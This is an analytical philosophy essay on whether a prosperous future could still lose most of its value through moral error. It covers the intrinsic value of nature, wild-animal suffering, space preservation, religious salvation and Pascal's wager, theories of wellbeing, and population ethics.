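If species and forests matter for their own sake, a society could give every person, animal and digital mind its proper weight and still make a grave error about nature. Most of the case against destroying nature doesn't depend on whether it matters for its own sake, because people need clean water and fertile soil, and animals need somewhere to live. These needs give nature instrumental value, or value as a means to something else. If nature also has intrinsic value, it is worth protecting even when nobody benefits.

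A million species face extinction, according to *Nature's Dangerous Decline 'Unprecedented'; Species Extinction Rates 'Accelerating'* (2019), which announced a global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body for biodiversity. IPBES also found that humans have significantly altered three-quarters of the land and about 66% of the seas, and that farming uses more than a third of the land surface and nearly 75% of freshwater.

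Dialogue Earth's *Global biodiversity is collapsing warn scientists* reports that the same assessment found that people in most places now get more food, energy and materials than ever, but increasingly at the expense of what nature can provide later. If this went on until civilisation collapsed, the future could lose nearly everything. But that would mostly be a failure of foresight, because the people who suffered from it would have wanted to avoid it. People may also need nature less as technology improves. A rich civilisation might make its food in factories, clean its own air and live contentedly on an Earth with no wild places. Whether it would have lost much depends largely on whether nature has value of its own.

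### The last man

In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person alive after a worldwide catastrophe, who destroys every animal and plant he can reach. He kills the animals painlessly and no humans are left to harm, but Routley thought he would still be acting wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) presents this as an argument that living things have intrinsic value, since that would explain why destroying them is wrong.

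Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, reads the original text more narrowly. Routley used the example against the principle that people may do as they like provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man obeys this principle, so if he acts wrongly, the principle is false. The example does not show what makes the act wrong. Routley considered amending the principle to cover harm to people who would be affected if they were there, but he thought this inadequate.

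The example has two further weaknesses as evidence about the value of nature. First, the last man kills animals, and even a painless death may deprive them of good lives. Second, we may be disapproving of his destructiveness rather than valuing what he destroys. A cleaner test would be an asteroid that sterilises a plant-covered planet that nobody would ever have visited. Some people think this would be a great loss, and others don't think it would matter at all.

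Moore's *Principia Ethica* has a similar thought experiment in which nobody destroys anything. He asked readers to compare the most beautiful world they could imagine with a heap of filth, where nobody could ever see either, and he thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. But he gave unseen beauty very little value, and by 1912, as Lamb notes, he had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling.

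Other philosophers place the value in species or ecosystems. The American forester Aldo Leopold judged an action right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the "biotic community". Holmes Rolston argued that wiping out a rare butterfly to raise the price of collectors' specimens would be wrong. He thought a species is usually worth more than any of its members because its extinction ends genetic possibilities and deliberately causing it shows disrespect for the processes that produce living things.

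Joel Feinberg objected in 1974 that only things with interests can have moral standing. A species doesn't want anything, and it is hard to see how a river could be better or worse off. Defenders can reply that a great painting has no interests either, yet many people think it would be a pity to burn one that nobody will see again. Newman, in *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, accepts that people can value an ecosystem for its own sake, but argues that this gives only limited reasons to protect it, which depend on people's attitudes. A duty that binds everyone would need a stronger kind of value, and he doubts that ecosystems have it, since they have no consciousness and no single welfare.

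He also objects that we can't settle conflicts just by knowing that things have intrinsic value. In his example, the managers of a protected rainforest restrict clearing and hunting by an Indigenous community that has lived there for generations. If the forest and the community both have intrinsic value, we still don't know which should take priority. The same problem arises when freedom and happiness conflict, since there is no agreed rule for weighing them either. But it matters a great deal here, because nature could have some intrinsic value and still be too small a part of the total for its loss to ruin a future.

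### How much nature would have to be worth

Suppose the value of the world is the sum of nature's own value and the value of everything else, and a civilisation gets everything else right but eliminates wild nature. This could remove most of the value even if nature carries less than half of it, because the value scale sets human extinction at 0 and wild nature could well outlive us. If it did, extinction would preserve the nature that this civilisation destroys.

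Let n be nature's share of the total value in the best feasible future. If nature would disappear along with humanity, a future without nature is worth 1 − n. If nature would survive us intact, that future is worth 1 − n/(1 − n).

| Nature's share of total value | Value of the future if nature would have died with us | Value of the future if nature would have outlived us |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
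| 33% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | −3 |

If nature would have outlived us, the future stops being mostly great once nature's share exceeds a third, and becomes worse than extinction once it exceeds half. If people could keep nature going longer than it would last alone, the correct figure lies between those in the two columns.

These shares are for total destruction. The Red List, kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, had assessed 175,909 species by July 2026 and classed over 49,500 of them, or 28%, as threatened (ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las* (2026)). If 28% of all species died out, and nature's value fell in the same proportion, its share would have to exceed 64% for the future to lose most of its value, even if nature would otherwise have outlived us. If nature's value depended instead on how much land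 people leave unaltered, and three-quarters of that value had gone, a share above 40% would be enough. Both calculations are crude, because the Red List does not cover a random sample of species and land that people have altered is seldom worthless.

Someone who gives nature half of the total value has to accept that a world of flourishing people without wilderness is no better than a wilderness without people. Some environmentalists believe this, but I suspect most mean only that the first world has lost something important. On that view, destroying nature is a real moral error but too small to remove most of the value by itself. The share lost would shrink further if civilisation spread to other stars, unless life on Earth has a value that nothing elsewhere could match.

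### Whether nature can recover

An abundant future could repair a good deal of environmental damage. People hunted the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, to extinction in the wild by the 1970s. Captive breeding saved it, and more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. But neither captive breeding nor restored wetlands could bring back the slender-billed curlew, a bird last seen in Morocco in 1995 that Down To Earth's *SOE 2026* lists among the confirmed extinctions.

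A later civilisation might be able to rebuild some extinct species from preserved DNA. Whether this would undo the loss depends on why species matter. If they matter for their beauty or variety, a good copy may be as valuable as the original. If they matter as products of a particular natural history, as Rolston's view suggests, a copy would lack that history. Many species will also leave no preserved DNA. Scientists still discover about 16,000 species a year, ABC Color reports, so others probably disappear before anyone has described them.

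Extinction may therefore be permanent, unlike the pollution of a river. But a permanent loss can be small, and most of this loss can still be avoided. The Red List classes 951 species as extinct, about 0.5% of those assessed, and far more as threatened.

### Whether wild animals have good lives

Many people who care about animals assume that protecting nature is good for the animals. The opposite view is that most wild animals' lives are not worth living, because most of them die very young.

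The argument starts from how animals reproduce. A cod can lay millions of eggs. If the population is stable, on average only two of a pair's offspring survive to breed, and the rest starve, fall ill or are eaten. A life of a few days that ends in a painful death probably contains more suffering than pleasure, so most lives are bad in any species that has many young.

This does not yet show that suffering outweighs happiness, because the survivors might have very good lives. Suppose each of the two survivors has a good life and each of the others has a short, bad one. The next table shows how bad the short lives must be to cancel out the good ones.

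| Young per pair | Share that die before breeding | Badness of each short life at which the total is 0, compared with the goodness of a survivor's life |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 80% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |

For species with thousands of young, even a slightly bad short life seems to be enough. The weak point is the assumption that all the young suffer. Many die as eggs or tiny larvae, before they could plausibly feel anything. If only 1% of those that die early become conscious, the figure for 1,000 young rises from 0.2% to 20%. Those that become conscious may also have some decent days before a quick death. Dying early is not itself suffering, even if it deprives the animal of a longer life.

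The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of how feelings evolve to argue in 1995 that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff reported an error in the model, and the corrected version does not imply that either predominates. The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit have argued that wild animals may often live much better than the pessimistic view suggests, and that until scientists can measure welfare in the wild, both sides are relying mostly on intuition. That seems right to me. The number of early deaths is good evidence that nature contains a great deal of suffering, but poor evidence that suffering exceeds enjoyment.

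Even if it does, leaving Earth's wildlife alone would not make a future worse than extinction, because the same animals would go on suffering without us. A civilisation could make its future negative by keeping wild nature alive for longer than it would otherwise last, or by spreading it. Suppose settlers stock each new planet with 10 trillion fish for every 8 billion people. If a year of a fish's life is on average bad, and more than 0.08% as bad as a year of human life is good, each new planet makes the universe worse. If a year of a fish's life is instead more than 0.08% as good as a human year, the fish add more value than the people, and a civilisation that took no animals would miss more than half of the value it could have achieved.

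A civilisation could try to keep nature and remove the suffering in it, perhaps with vaccines or contraceptives for wild animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill include both aims in their common-sense utopia, where Earth is "an untrammelled natural paradise" with minimal suffering among animals. But these aims may conflict. If predators, parasites and hunger cause most of the suffering, preventing it would mean managing nearly every ecosystem on Earth, and someone who shares Rolston's respect for natural processes might say that this would leave little wild nature.

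### Keeping space untouched

The conflict becomes much larger once a civilisation can reach other stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that, on certain environmentalist views, settling the stars widely might be a catastrophe however people divided them up, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve forever. Others think a planet full of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces. On their view, such a preserve would waste most of what humanity could achieve.

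The arguments for valuing nature on Earth don't extend easily to barren planets. The last man in the thought experiment destroys living things, and Leopold and Rolston were concerned with species and the communities they form. A lifeless planet has none of these, so the case for preserving one needs a further argument, such as that untouched places have value even without life, or that unseen beauty matters more than Moore thought. People who give great weight to suffering have a different reason to leave space empty, since there is no suffering where nothing lives.

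The two sides are far apart. Suppose, for example, that those who favour settlement think value is proportional to the share of the reachable universe that people settle and use well. Those who favour preservation might think that a good civilisation that stays at home is worth 1, and that settling everything else would subtract 10.

| Share of the universe settled | Value if settlement is good | Value if preservation is good |
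|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4 |
| 100% | 1 | −9 |

The future is mostly great on the first view only if people settle at least half the universe, and on the second only if they settle at most 5%, so no share satisfies both. If settling everything subtracted only 1 instead of 10, an even split would just reach 0.5 on each view. Whether dividing space can satisfy both views therefore depends on how bad preservationists think settlement is.

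People can settle an untouched planet later but can't make a settled one untouched again, which is a reason to wait. But waiting works only if everybody does it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that settlement could begin within years or decades if artificial intelligence drives explosive industrial growth, and that the early settlers would claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available. The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a civilisation that waited long enough would lose much of what supporters of settlement hope for, even if it eventually agreed with them.

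## Religious duties and infinite stakes

Whether we settle the stars affects what happens over billions of years, but many religions hold that what people do and believe in this life affects them forever. If one of these religions is true, a civilisation could treat animals, nature and digital minds exactly as it should and still fail at what matters most.

A religious error could take several forms. People might worship the wrong god, worship the right one in the wrong way, or stop worshipping. They might lose a way of life that their tradition holds sacred. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on some religious views, technological progress could continue to erode such ways of life. A tradition can die if enough children leave it, even when nobody bans its practices. A society might also fail to bring people to salvation, which in Christianity means rescue from sin and its punishment.

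These errors don't quite fit the definition of moral error, because they may rest on a mistake of fact. A believer and an atheist could agree that people should obey a perfectly good creator if there is one, and disagree only about whether there is. But the future would lose just as much value whether the mistake was moral or factual.

The opposite error is to organise a society around a false religion. If its members merely spend an hour a day in prayer, they lose little and may gain a community. They could lose far more if their religion led them to persecute dissenters, ban valuable ways of living, or neglect the future because they expected the world to end.

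### One path, several paths or salvation for all

The stakes of a religious error depend on what a tradition teaches about those who make it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hell is temporary and fairly peripheral in religions whose main aim is to escape the cycle of rebirth, whereas traditional Judaism, Christianity and Islam teach that the wicked go to a permanent hell.

Traditions also differ on who is saved and what happens to the damned. Exclusivists think only one faith leads to salvation. Inclusivists think a much wider range of beliefs and actions may be enough, and universalists expect everyone to be saved eventually. Annihilationists think God destroys the damned in the end instead of tormenting them forever.

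If everyone is eventually saved, as universalists believe, people in an unbelieving civilisation may miss something precious for a while, but nobody loses it permanently. An exclusivist who believes that unbelievers face eternal torment would see the same civilisation as the worst disaster imaginable, however pleasant life in it may be.

### Birth as a misfortune

The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in *Birth as a Grave Misfortune* (2010) that traditional Christian beliefs about hell conflict with the ordinary view that people may have children. Himma (2016), in *The Ethics Of Subjecting a Child to the Risk of Eternal Torment*, defends the argument against a critic. He claims that these four statements can't all be true:

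1. Some people go to hell, where God punishes them with eternal torment worse than anything in this life.
2. Only those who have genuine Christian faith before they die escape this punishment.
3. It is wrong to have a child if one rationally believes there is a sufficiently high chance that the child will suffer severe harm for as long as it exists.
4. It is generally permissible to have children.

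Only about a third of the world's people call themselves Christians, so the first two statements imply that at least two-thirds are heading for hell. The third then implies that people should stop having children, which contradicts the fourth. To support the third, Himma imagines a couple who know that any child they conceive in the next two weeks will be kidnapped, tortured and killed. Surely they should wait. He thinks Christians should give up either the traditional doctrine of hell or exclusive salvation. He does not conclude that having children is wrong.

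Himma's argument is about what parents may do. Whether a future full of unbelievers would be worse than extinction is a separate question, which depends on how the good of heaven compares with the bad of hell. Suppose for now that both are finite, and that it takes k people in heaven to make up for one in hell. If we ignore life on Earth, then by the earlier formula for goods and bads, the future has negative value when more than 1/(1 + k) of people go to hell.

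| What happens to future people | Share lost | When the future is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivism is true and nobody believes | 100% | Always |
| Exclusivism is true and a third believe | 67% | k above 0.5 |
| Exclusivism is true and 82% believe | 18% | k above 4.6 |
| Inclusivism is true and 1% go to hell | 1% | k above 99 |
| Annihilationism is true and a third believe | 67% | Never |
| Universalism is true | 0% | Never |

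The annihilationist future has a third of the value it would have if everyone reached heaven, so it falls short of mostly great but is still better than extinction. The exclusivist future with the same number of believers has negative value even if hell is only as bad as heaven is good, and if there are no believers, every birth makes it worse.

The 82% figure comes from Himma's dispute with Bawulski (2013), who objected that worldwide averages are a poor guide to how devout parents' own children will turn out. Himma replies with a study in which about 82% of adolescents with religious parents remained as committed as their parents into their twenties. That is close to the five-in-six chance of surviving a round of Russian roulette, which he would not play for any prize. In the table's terms, refusing a five-in-six chance of heaven because of a one-in-six chance of hell means k is above 5.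 Anyone who shares Himma's reaction should therefore think that even a future of devout families would have negative value if exclusivism is true and 18% of their children are lost. But religious commitment at 25 is only a rough guide to faith at death, since people can later leave a religion or return to it.

Bawulski also objects that people go to hell for their sins, not for being born, and that their punishment is just. Himma answers that it would still be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to commit crimes and spend most of his life in a terrible prison, even if he deserved it. Himma seems right about the parents, but Bawulski's objection is stronger when we ask about the value of the future. A believer who agrees with Moore about punishing the vicious could hold that hell makes the future no worse, or even makes it better. Others deny that anyone could deserve hell. *Hell yes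 Moorean reasons to reject three objections* (2024), a paper that defends the possibility of damnation, sets out Laura Ekstrom's argument that ending up in hell can't be a person's own fault.

Bawulski also replies that Himma's principle would apply to God, who would then create only people who will be saved. Bawulski thinks this is a reason to reject the principle. Himma answers that different moral principles may apply to God, or that we may be unable to tell how ours apply to him. The puzzle also arises without Himma's principle. Reasonable Faith's *Doctrine of Christ (Part 49)*, a lesson that defends the need for faith in Christ, asks why God created the world at all if he knew that so many would be lost. A believer who is sure that God had a good reason can infer that a world with many damned people is still worth having, even without knowing why.

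A more generous view of salvation may not avoid Himma's conclusion. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* argues that if parents should be very averse to risk, any chance of eternal torment makes it wrong to have children, even if most people are saved. A safer way to avoid the conclusion is to adopt a milder view of hell, as C. S. Lewis did, or to give up the belief that hell lasts forever.

### A Christian case for survival

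Other Christian beliefs strongly support keeping humanity alive. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) draws three arguments for this from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Riedener restricts them to cases where humanity destroys itself and leaves no intelligent successor.

According to the first argument, God has given humans a natural inclination to have and raise children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we destroyed ourselves, we would fail in this duty together and could never make up for it. The second argument is about pride. Decisions over life and death belong to God, and a species that died from technology it could not control would have overestimated its powers and prevented a vast number of lives. The third is that humans are the only physical creatures made in God's image, so creation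 would lose its most valuable part without us.

Riedener argues that Christians should guard against extinction even if they trust that a loving God would not let us die out, just as they still stop at red lights. Not intending extinction doesn't excuse us either, since Aquinas blamed people who kill through lack of due care. Riedener thinks the duty not to destroy ourselves is as strict as the duty not to kill, so a generation can't make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor.

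Riedener's conclusion resembles that of people who want to save humanity for the sake of future welfare, but his reasons differ. He describes a future in which ten billion people at a time live 100-year lives for a billion years, for a total of 10¹⁷ lives. On a view that adds up welfare, raising the chance of this future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a billion good lives. But if exclusivism is true and two-thirds of those people go to hell, about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ people would be damned, and extinction may be better on the same view. This doesn't affect Riedener's first two arguments, which imply that we must not destroy ourselves, whatever the total welfare.

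His third argument concerns the value of the world, but it does little to show how good a surviving future would be. If the mere existence of creatures in God's image matters most, a small and mediocre civilisation might secure most of the value. Christians have also disagreed about whether humanity should continue. Riedener notes that Paul seems to have thought it best for everyone to be celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil.

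### Pascal's wager

So far we have treated heaven and hell as finite. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that one should "wager" for God, by believing or by living as a believer, because the possible reward is infinite. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, present the choice in this way, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite:

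| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Do not wager for God | f₂ | f₃ |

To find the expected value of each option, we multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

Wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

Do not wager for God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite.

Any nonzero chance of an infinite reward, however small, has a greater expected value than a guaranteed finite one. If the reward were finite, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify giving up one unit of happiness only if the reward exceeded a billion units. An infinite reward exceeds every such threshold. By the same calculation, a civilisation should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia that offers no chance of salvation in exchange for any chance of salvation at all.

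If salvation is infinitely valuable, a poor chance of it also has the same expected value as a good one. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is still infinite, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true if you wager only after winning a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* adds the case of someone who ignores the argument and goes out for a hamburger. There is some chance that they will end up as a believer anyway, so going for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. Pascal wanted to show that wagering for God is better than every alternative, but by this reasoning almost every alternative has the same expected value.

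### Rival gods

Pascal's table includes only one god, and Denis Diderot pointed out that an imam could reason the same way. Suppose there are two possible gods, each of whom gives followers infinite bliss and sends the other's followers to infinite torment.

| | God A exists (probability p) | God B exists (probability q) | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | ∞ | −∞ | finite |
| Follow B | −∞ | ∞ | finite |

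The expected value of following A is p × ∞ − q × ∞ plus a finite amount, which comes to ∞ − ∞. The expected value of following B is also ∞ − ∞. This is undefined, because subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0. So we can't use expected value to decide which god to follow, or whether to follow either. Hájek and Jackson doubt that Pascal thought damnation was infinitely bad. But if only the rewards are infinite, the two options tie, so expected value still doesn't favor either god.

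Other gods are easy to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The possibility of such a god undermines even the modest advice to believe in some god.

The most natural response is to choose the religion most likely to be true. Hájek and Jackson give the example of choosing between a 90% and a 10% chance of an infinite good, where taking the 90% chance seems obviously right. Some defenders of Pascal give little or no probability to invented gods that no tradition supports, and others argue that a perfect God is the simplest hypothesis. Choosing the most probable religion could restore an answer, but a very unstable one. If someone gave one religion a 1.1% chance of being true and its rival 1%, that tiny difference would outweigh every finite consideration, and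 a slight change of mind would reverse the decision.

The size of a religion's following is also weak evidence of its truth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points to the long history of conversion by conquest, and to the Mormon Church, whose president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government to end the practice.

### Ways of resisting infinite stakes

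Even if salvation has only finite value, perhaps because a human being could appreciate it only finitely, the advice may not change. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal's audience is finite, so some member of it gives God's existence the lowest positive probability, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that person. Avoiding this conclusion requires a fairly low limit on the value of salvation. If salvation could be at most ten times as good as common-sense utopia, a 1% chance of it would not be worth giving up that utopia. But few believers would accept such a limit.

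An atheist can escape the argument by giving God's existence a probability of exactly zero, since zero times infinity is usually treated as zero. That requires certainty that God does not exist, but the evidence seems incomplete. Someone could instead refuse to give a probability, since Pascal himself wrote that "reason can decide nothing here". There would then be no expected value to calculate.

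A more popular suggestion is to ignore very small probabilities. Bostrom imagines a mugger who has no weapon but promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. Most people find this absurd and want a rule that lets them treat such chances as zero.

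A good rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to find. Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that anyone who won't let tiny chances of enormous goods outweigh modest certainties must either be implausibly averse to risk or have preferences that violate transitivity. Even a good rule would help only people who think religion is about as unlikely as the mugger's promise in Pascal's mugging. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a traditional religion is true can't dismiss that chance as negligible.

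### Why the value scale breaks down

Moorhouse and MacAskill list wrong decisions about infinite value among the ways a future could go badly wrong, but their scale can't measure the loss. Suppose the best feasible future contains infinite bliss, and we look for a gamble between it and extinction that is exactly as good as a common-sense utopia where nobody is saved. A gamble with any chance of infinite bliss is better than the utopia, and one with no chance is certain extinction, which is worse. No probability makes the two equal, which violates continuity, so the utopia has no place on the scale. Giving the utopia a value of 0 would not solve the problem, because it would then count as no better than extinction.

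The scale can't compare infinite futures with one another either. If each saved person enjoys infinite bliss, a future in which a tenth of humanity reaches heaven has the same infinite total as one in which everyone does. A missionary would say that the first has lost nine-tenths of what matters. A theory that ranked infinite goods by how many people receive them could account for this loss, but it would need a different scale.

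Anyone who believes in exclusive and eternal salvation can accept the fragility argument without assuming that value multiplies, because they already believe that one wrong answer loses everything of lasting importance. Everyone else faces an awkward choice about whether to give infinite stakes any weight. If they do, then abortion, farming and the fate of the stars matter only for their effect on salvation, unless two options affect salvation equally. If they don't, they set aside what billions of people consider the most important question. They can still weigh finite religious losses, such as the death of a sacred tradition or a punishment that ends, against the finite stakes of other moral views. Communities with different gods might also be able to keep their traditions side by side, though for an exclusivist this may mean letting the members of other communities be lost forever.

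## Errors that prosperity would not remove: wellbeing, population and scale

Someone who gives no weight to infinite stakes might hope that wealth and freedom would remove most other moral errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this outlook "easygoing liberalism". On this view, abundance and liberty are enough for a mostly-great future because what matters is that people can live as they want.

To test this, they describe a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can join many different groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. Nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

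This description leaves open what the people's happiness consists of, whether a hundred billion is the right number, and what happens to the rest of the universe. A society could get all three wrong without giving any of its members a reason to complain, so getting richer would not correct the mistakes.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing:

- Hedonism: only the quality of a person's experiences matters.
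- Preference satisfaction: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want.
- Objective-list theories: goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better, over and above the pleasure they bring.

At present it rarely matters which account of wellbeing is correct. Money, education and medicine help people on all three, and people mostly want and enjoy friendship and knowledge. In their notes, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this agreement is unsurprising, because the successful theories are those that fit our shared judgements about ordinary lives. They compare the theories to different curves that pass through the same few points but can be far apart everywhere else.

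An advanced civilisation could create beings whose lives are very unlike ours. It might fill the universe with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Or it might create beings that feel very little and have a few simple wants, all of them satisfied.

| Future | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness machines | Perhaps the best possible | Good if bliss is what they want | Perhaps almost worthless |
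| People with full lives of friendship, achievement and discovery | Perhaps a huge waste of resources | Good if they get what they want | Perhaps the best possible |
| Beings with little feeling and a few satisfied wants | Almost worthless | Perhaps the best possible | Almost worthless |

Suppose a happiness machine produces 1,000 times as much pleasure as a person does with the same resources. If hedonism is true and a universe of such machines is the best feasible future, a universe of flourishing people is worth only 0.1% as much.

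On an objective-list theory, the value of the machines depends on how goods combine. If pleasure makes up a fifth of the value of a good human life, and the values of different goods add up, the machines still produce 200 times as much value as people do with the same resources. Objective-list theorists can think the machines almost worthless only if they hold that pleasure is worth little without autonomy or understanding, or that there is a limit to how much value pleasure can add. Defenders of preference satisfaction face a similar problem with beings that want very little. They could ignore wants that somebody designed to be easy to satisfy, but would then have to explain why wants that come from evolution and upbringing count.

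Prosperity makes these disagreements more important, because only a technically advanced society can produce bliss without friendship, or satisfy wants without producing any feeling. Freedom only partly protects against error. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because it considers them unnatural or a threat to order, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Few people would miss a banned experience that nobody had ever had.

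### How many lives, and how long

Population ethics asks how to compare populations of different sizes. These are three of the main answers:

- The total view: the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it.
- Critical-level views: subtract a fixed positive amount from each life's wellbeing, then add up the results.
- Variable-value views: both total and average wellbeing matter. As *Population Ethics*, an online survey of these theories, explains, such views are close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

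The total view implies that we can improve the world by adding lives that are barely worth living. Thornley notes that some people find this distasteful, and that critical-level views avoid it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that a critical-level view can also be understood as the total view combined with the belief that death is bad in itself. Each life ends in one death, so the badness of death reduces the value of every life by the same amount.

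To see how much the choice of view can matter, suppose a civilisation has the resources for a million years of happy life. It could support 100 people for 10,000 years each, 10,000 people for 100 years each, or a million people for one year each. Suppose also that later years add less wellbeing than earlier ones, so that a person's lifetime wellbeing is ten times the square root of the years they live. Each person's lifetime wellbeing would then be 1,000, 100 or 10, respectively.

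On the total view, the million short lives are worth 1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million. On a critical-level view with a level of 20, they are worth 1,000,000 × (10 − 20) = −10 million, even though everyone is happy. For the variable-value view, suppose value is average wellbeing multiplied by 100n/(n + 100), where n is the number of people. The multiplier is close to n when n is small and never exceeds 100.

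The table gives each population's value as a fraction of the best of the three on the same view.

| Population | Total view | Critical-level view | Variable-value view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lives of 10,000 years | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 10,000 lives of 100 years | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 lives of one year | 1 | −12.5 | 0.02 |

Each population is best on one view and scores at most 0.2 on the other two. But this depends on the assumption that later years of a life add less than earlier ones. If each year added one unit, however long the life, all three populations would have the same total, and the 100 very long lives would be best on the other two views. The civilisation could then satisfy all three views at once.

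Every existing theory faces serious objections. A critical-level view with the level set at 20, for example, ranks 100,000 miserable lives above the million short, happy lives, because the miserable lives, with a wellbeing of −50 each, are worth −7 million. Greaves (2017) reports in *Population axiology* that such objections are no coincidence, since philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy all of various sets of attractive principles. Choosing a theory therefore seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up. The number of lives can still matter when we are unsure which theory is right. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that one way of handling this uncertainty increasingly favours the total and critical-level views as the number of lives grows, even for someone who thinks those views unlikely.

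On a person-affecting view, we have no reason to add happy lives to the world except for their effects on others, so common-sense utopia loses nothing by having only a hundred billion people at a time. If the total view is correct, the missing people could account for most of the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, to people today, a larger society does not intuitively seem better, other things being equal, even if the extra people would be glad to be alive. The inhabitants of a small utopia might never suspect that anything was wrong, because people who never exist can't complain.

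### Twenty billion galaxies

The total view is the standard example of a linear view, on which achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used well. On such a view, each region of space and time contributes value independently of what happens elsewhere.

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies. If an ideal society filled only the Milky Way, it would achieve just one part in 20 billion of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. A mostly-great future would need at least ten billion galaxies, even if people used each of them perfectly.

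Common-sense utopia might use only a small part of our own solar system. MacAskill (2025), replying to a comment on the series' introductory post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, points out that the sun produces two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. On a linear view, even a perfect society around one of the 10²² stars that humanity could affect would be worth only about 10⁻²². The 0.0001 that Moorhouse and MacAskill assign to common-sense utopia in their example is therefore very generous.

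A society can also misjudge how much the distant future matters. Suppose a policy would make the year 2100 one unit better, but make every year from 2300 until a million years from now half a unit worse. A society that gives each year 2% less weight than the one before would count the losses as only 0.44 units and adopt the policy. Without this discount, the losses come to about 500,000 units. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's notes, the losses begin in 2250, which is slightly too early for the example to work. The discounted losses would then be about 1.2 units, more than the gain.

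### The best use of a galaxy

Spreading across the universe would not be enough for a mostly-great future if people used its resources badly. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet and last for ages, or it might be a computer no bigger than a sugar cube that produces a brief experience of bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses probably produce far more value than almost any other use of the same resources.

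The next table assumes that people use everything within reach, and shows how much has to go to the best use.

| Value of an ordinary use, compared with the best | Value of the future if every use is ordinary | Share the best use needs for a mostly-great future | Share it needs for a eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | None | 80% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 38% | 88% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 49% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 50% | 90% |

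Moorhouse and MacAskill write that linear views require almost all resources to go to some very specific use. By their own definitions, a eutopia requires this, but a mostly-great future needs only about half. Even half is very demanding, because a civilisation that filled every galaxy with happy, free people would be worth 0.01 if their way of life were 1% as good as the best use.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support their claim about the best uses with examples of very unequal distributions, such as those of wealth, city size and the effectiveness of health programmes. Experiences may also vary enormously in value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating.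 But in one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Human brains are very similar to one another, so other kinds of mind might be capable of far better experiences than either writer had.

This evidence is weak. The distribution of city sizes is little evidence of what is valuable in itself, and people can't easily judge from memory whether one experience was twice as intense as another. The enormous number of possible uses of matter seems to me a better reason. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the lives humans happen to like were even half as good as the best thing we could make from the same matter, unless what is good depends on what humans like.

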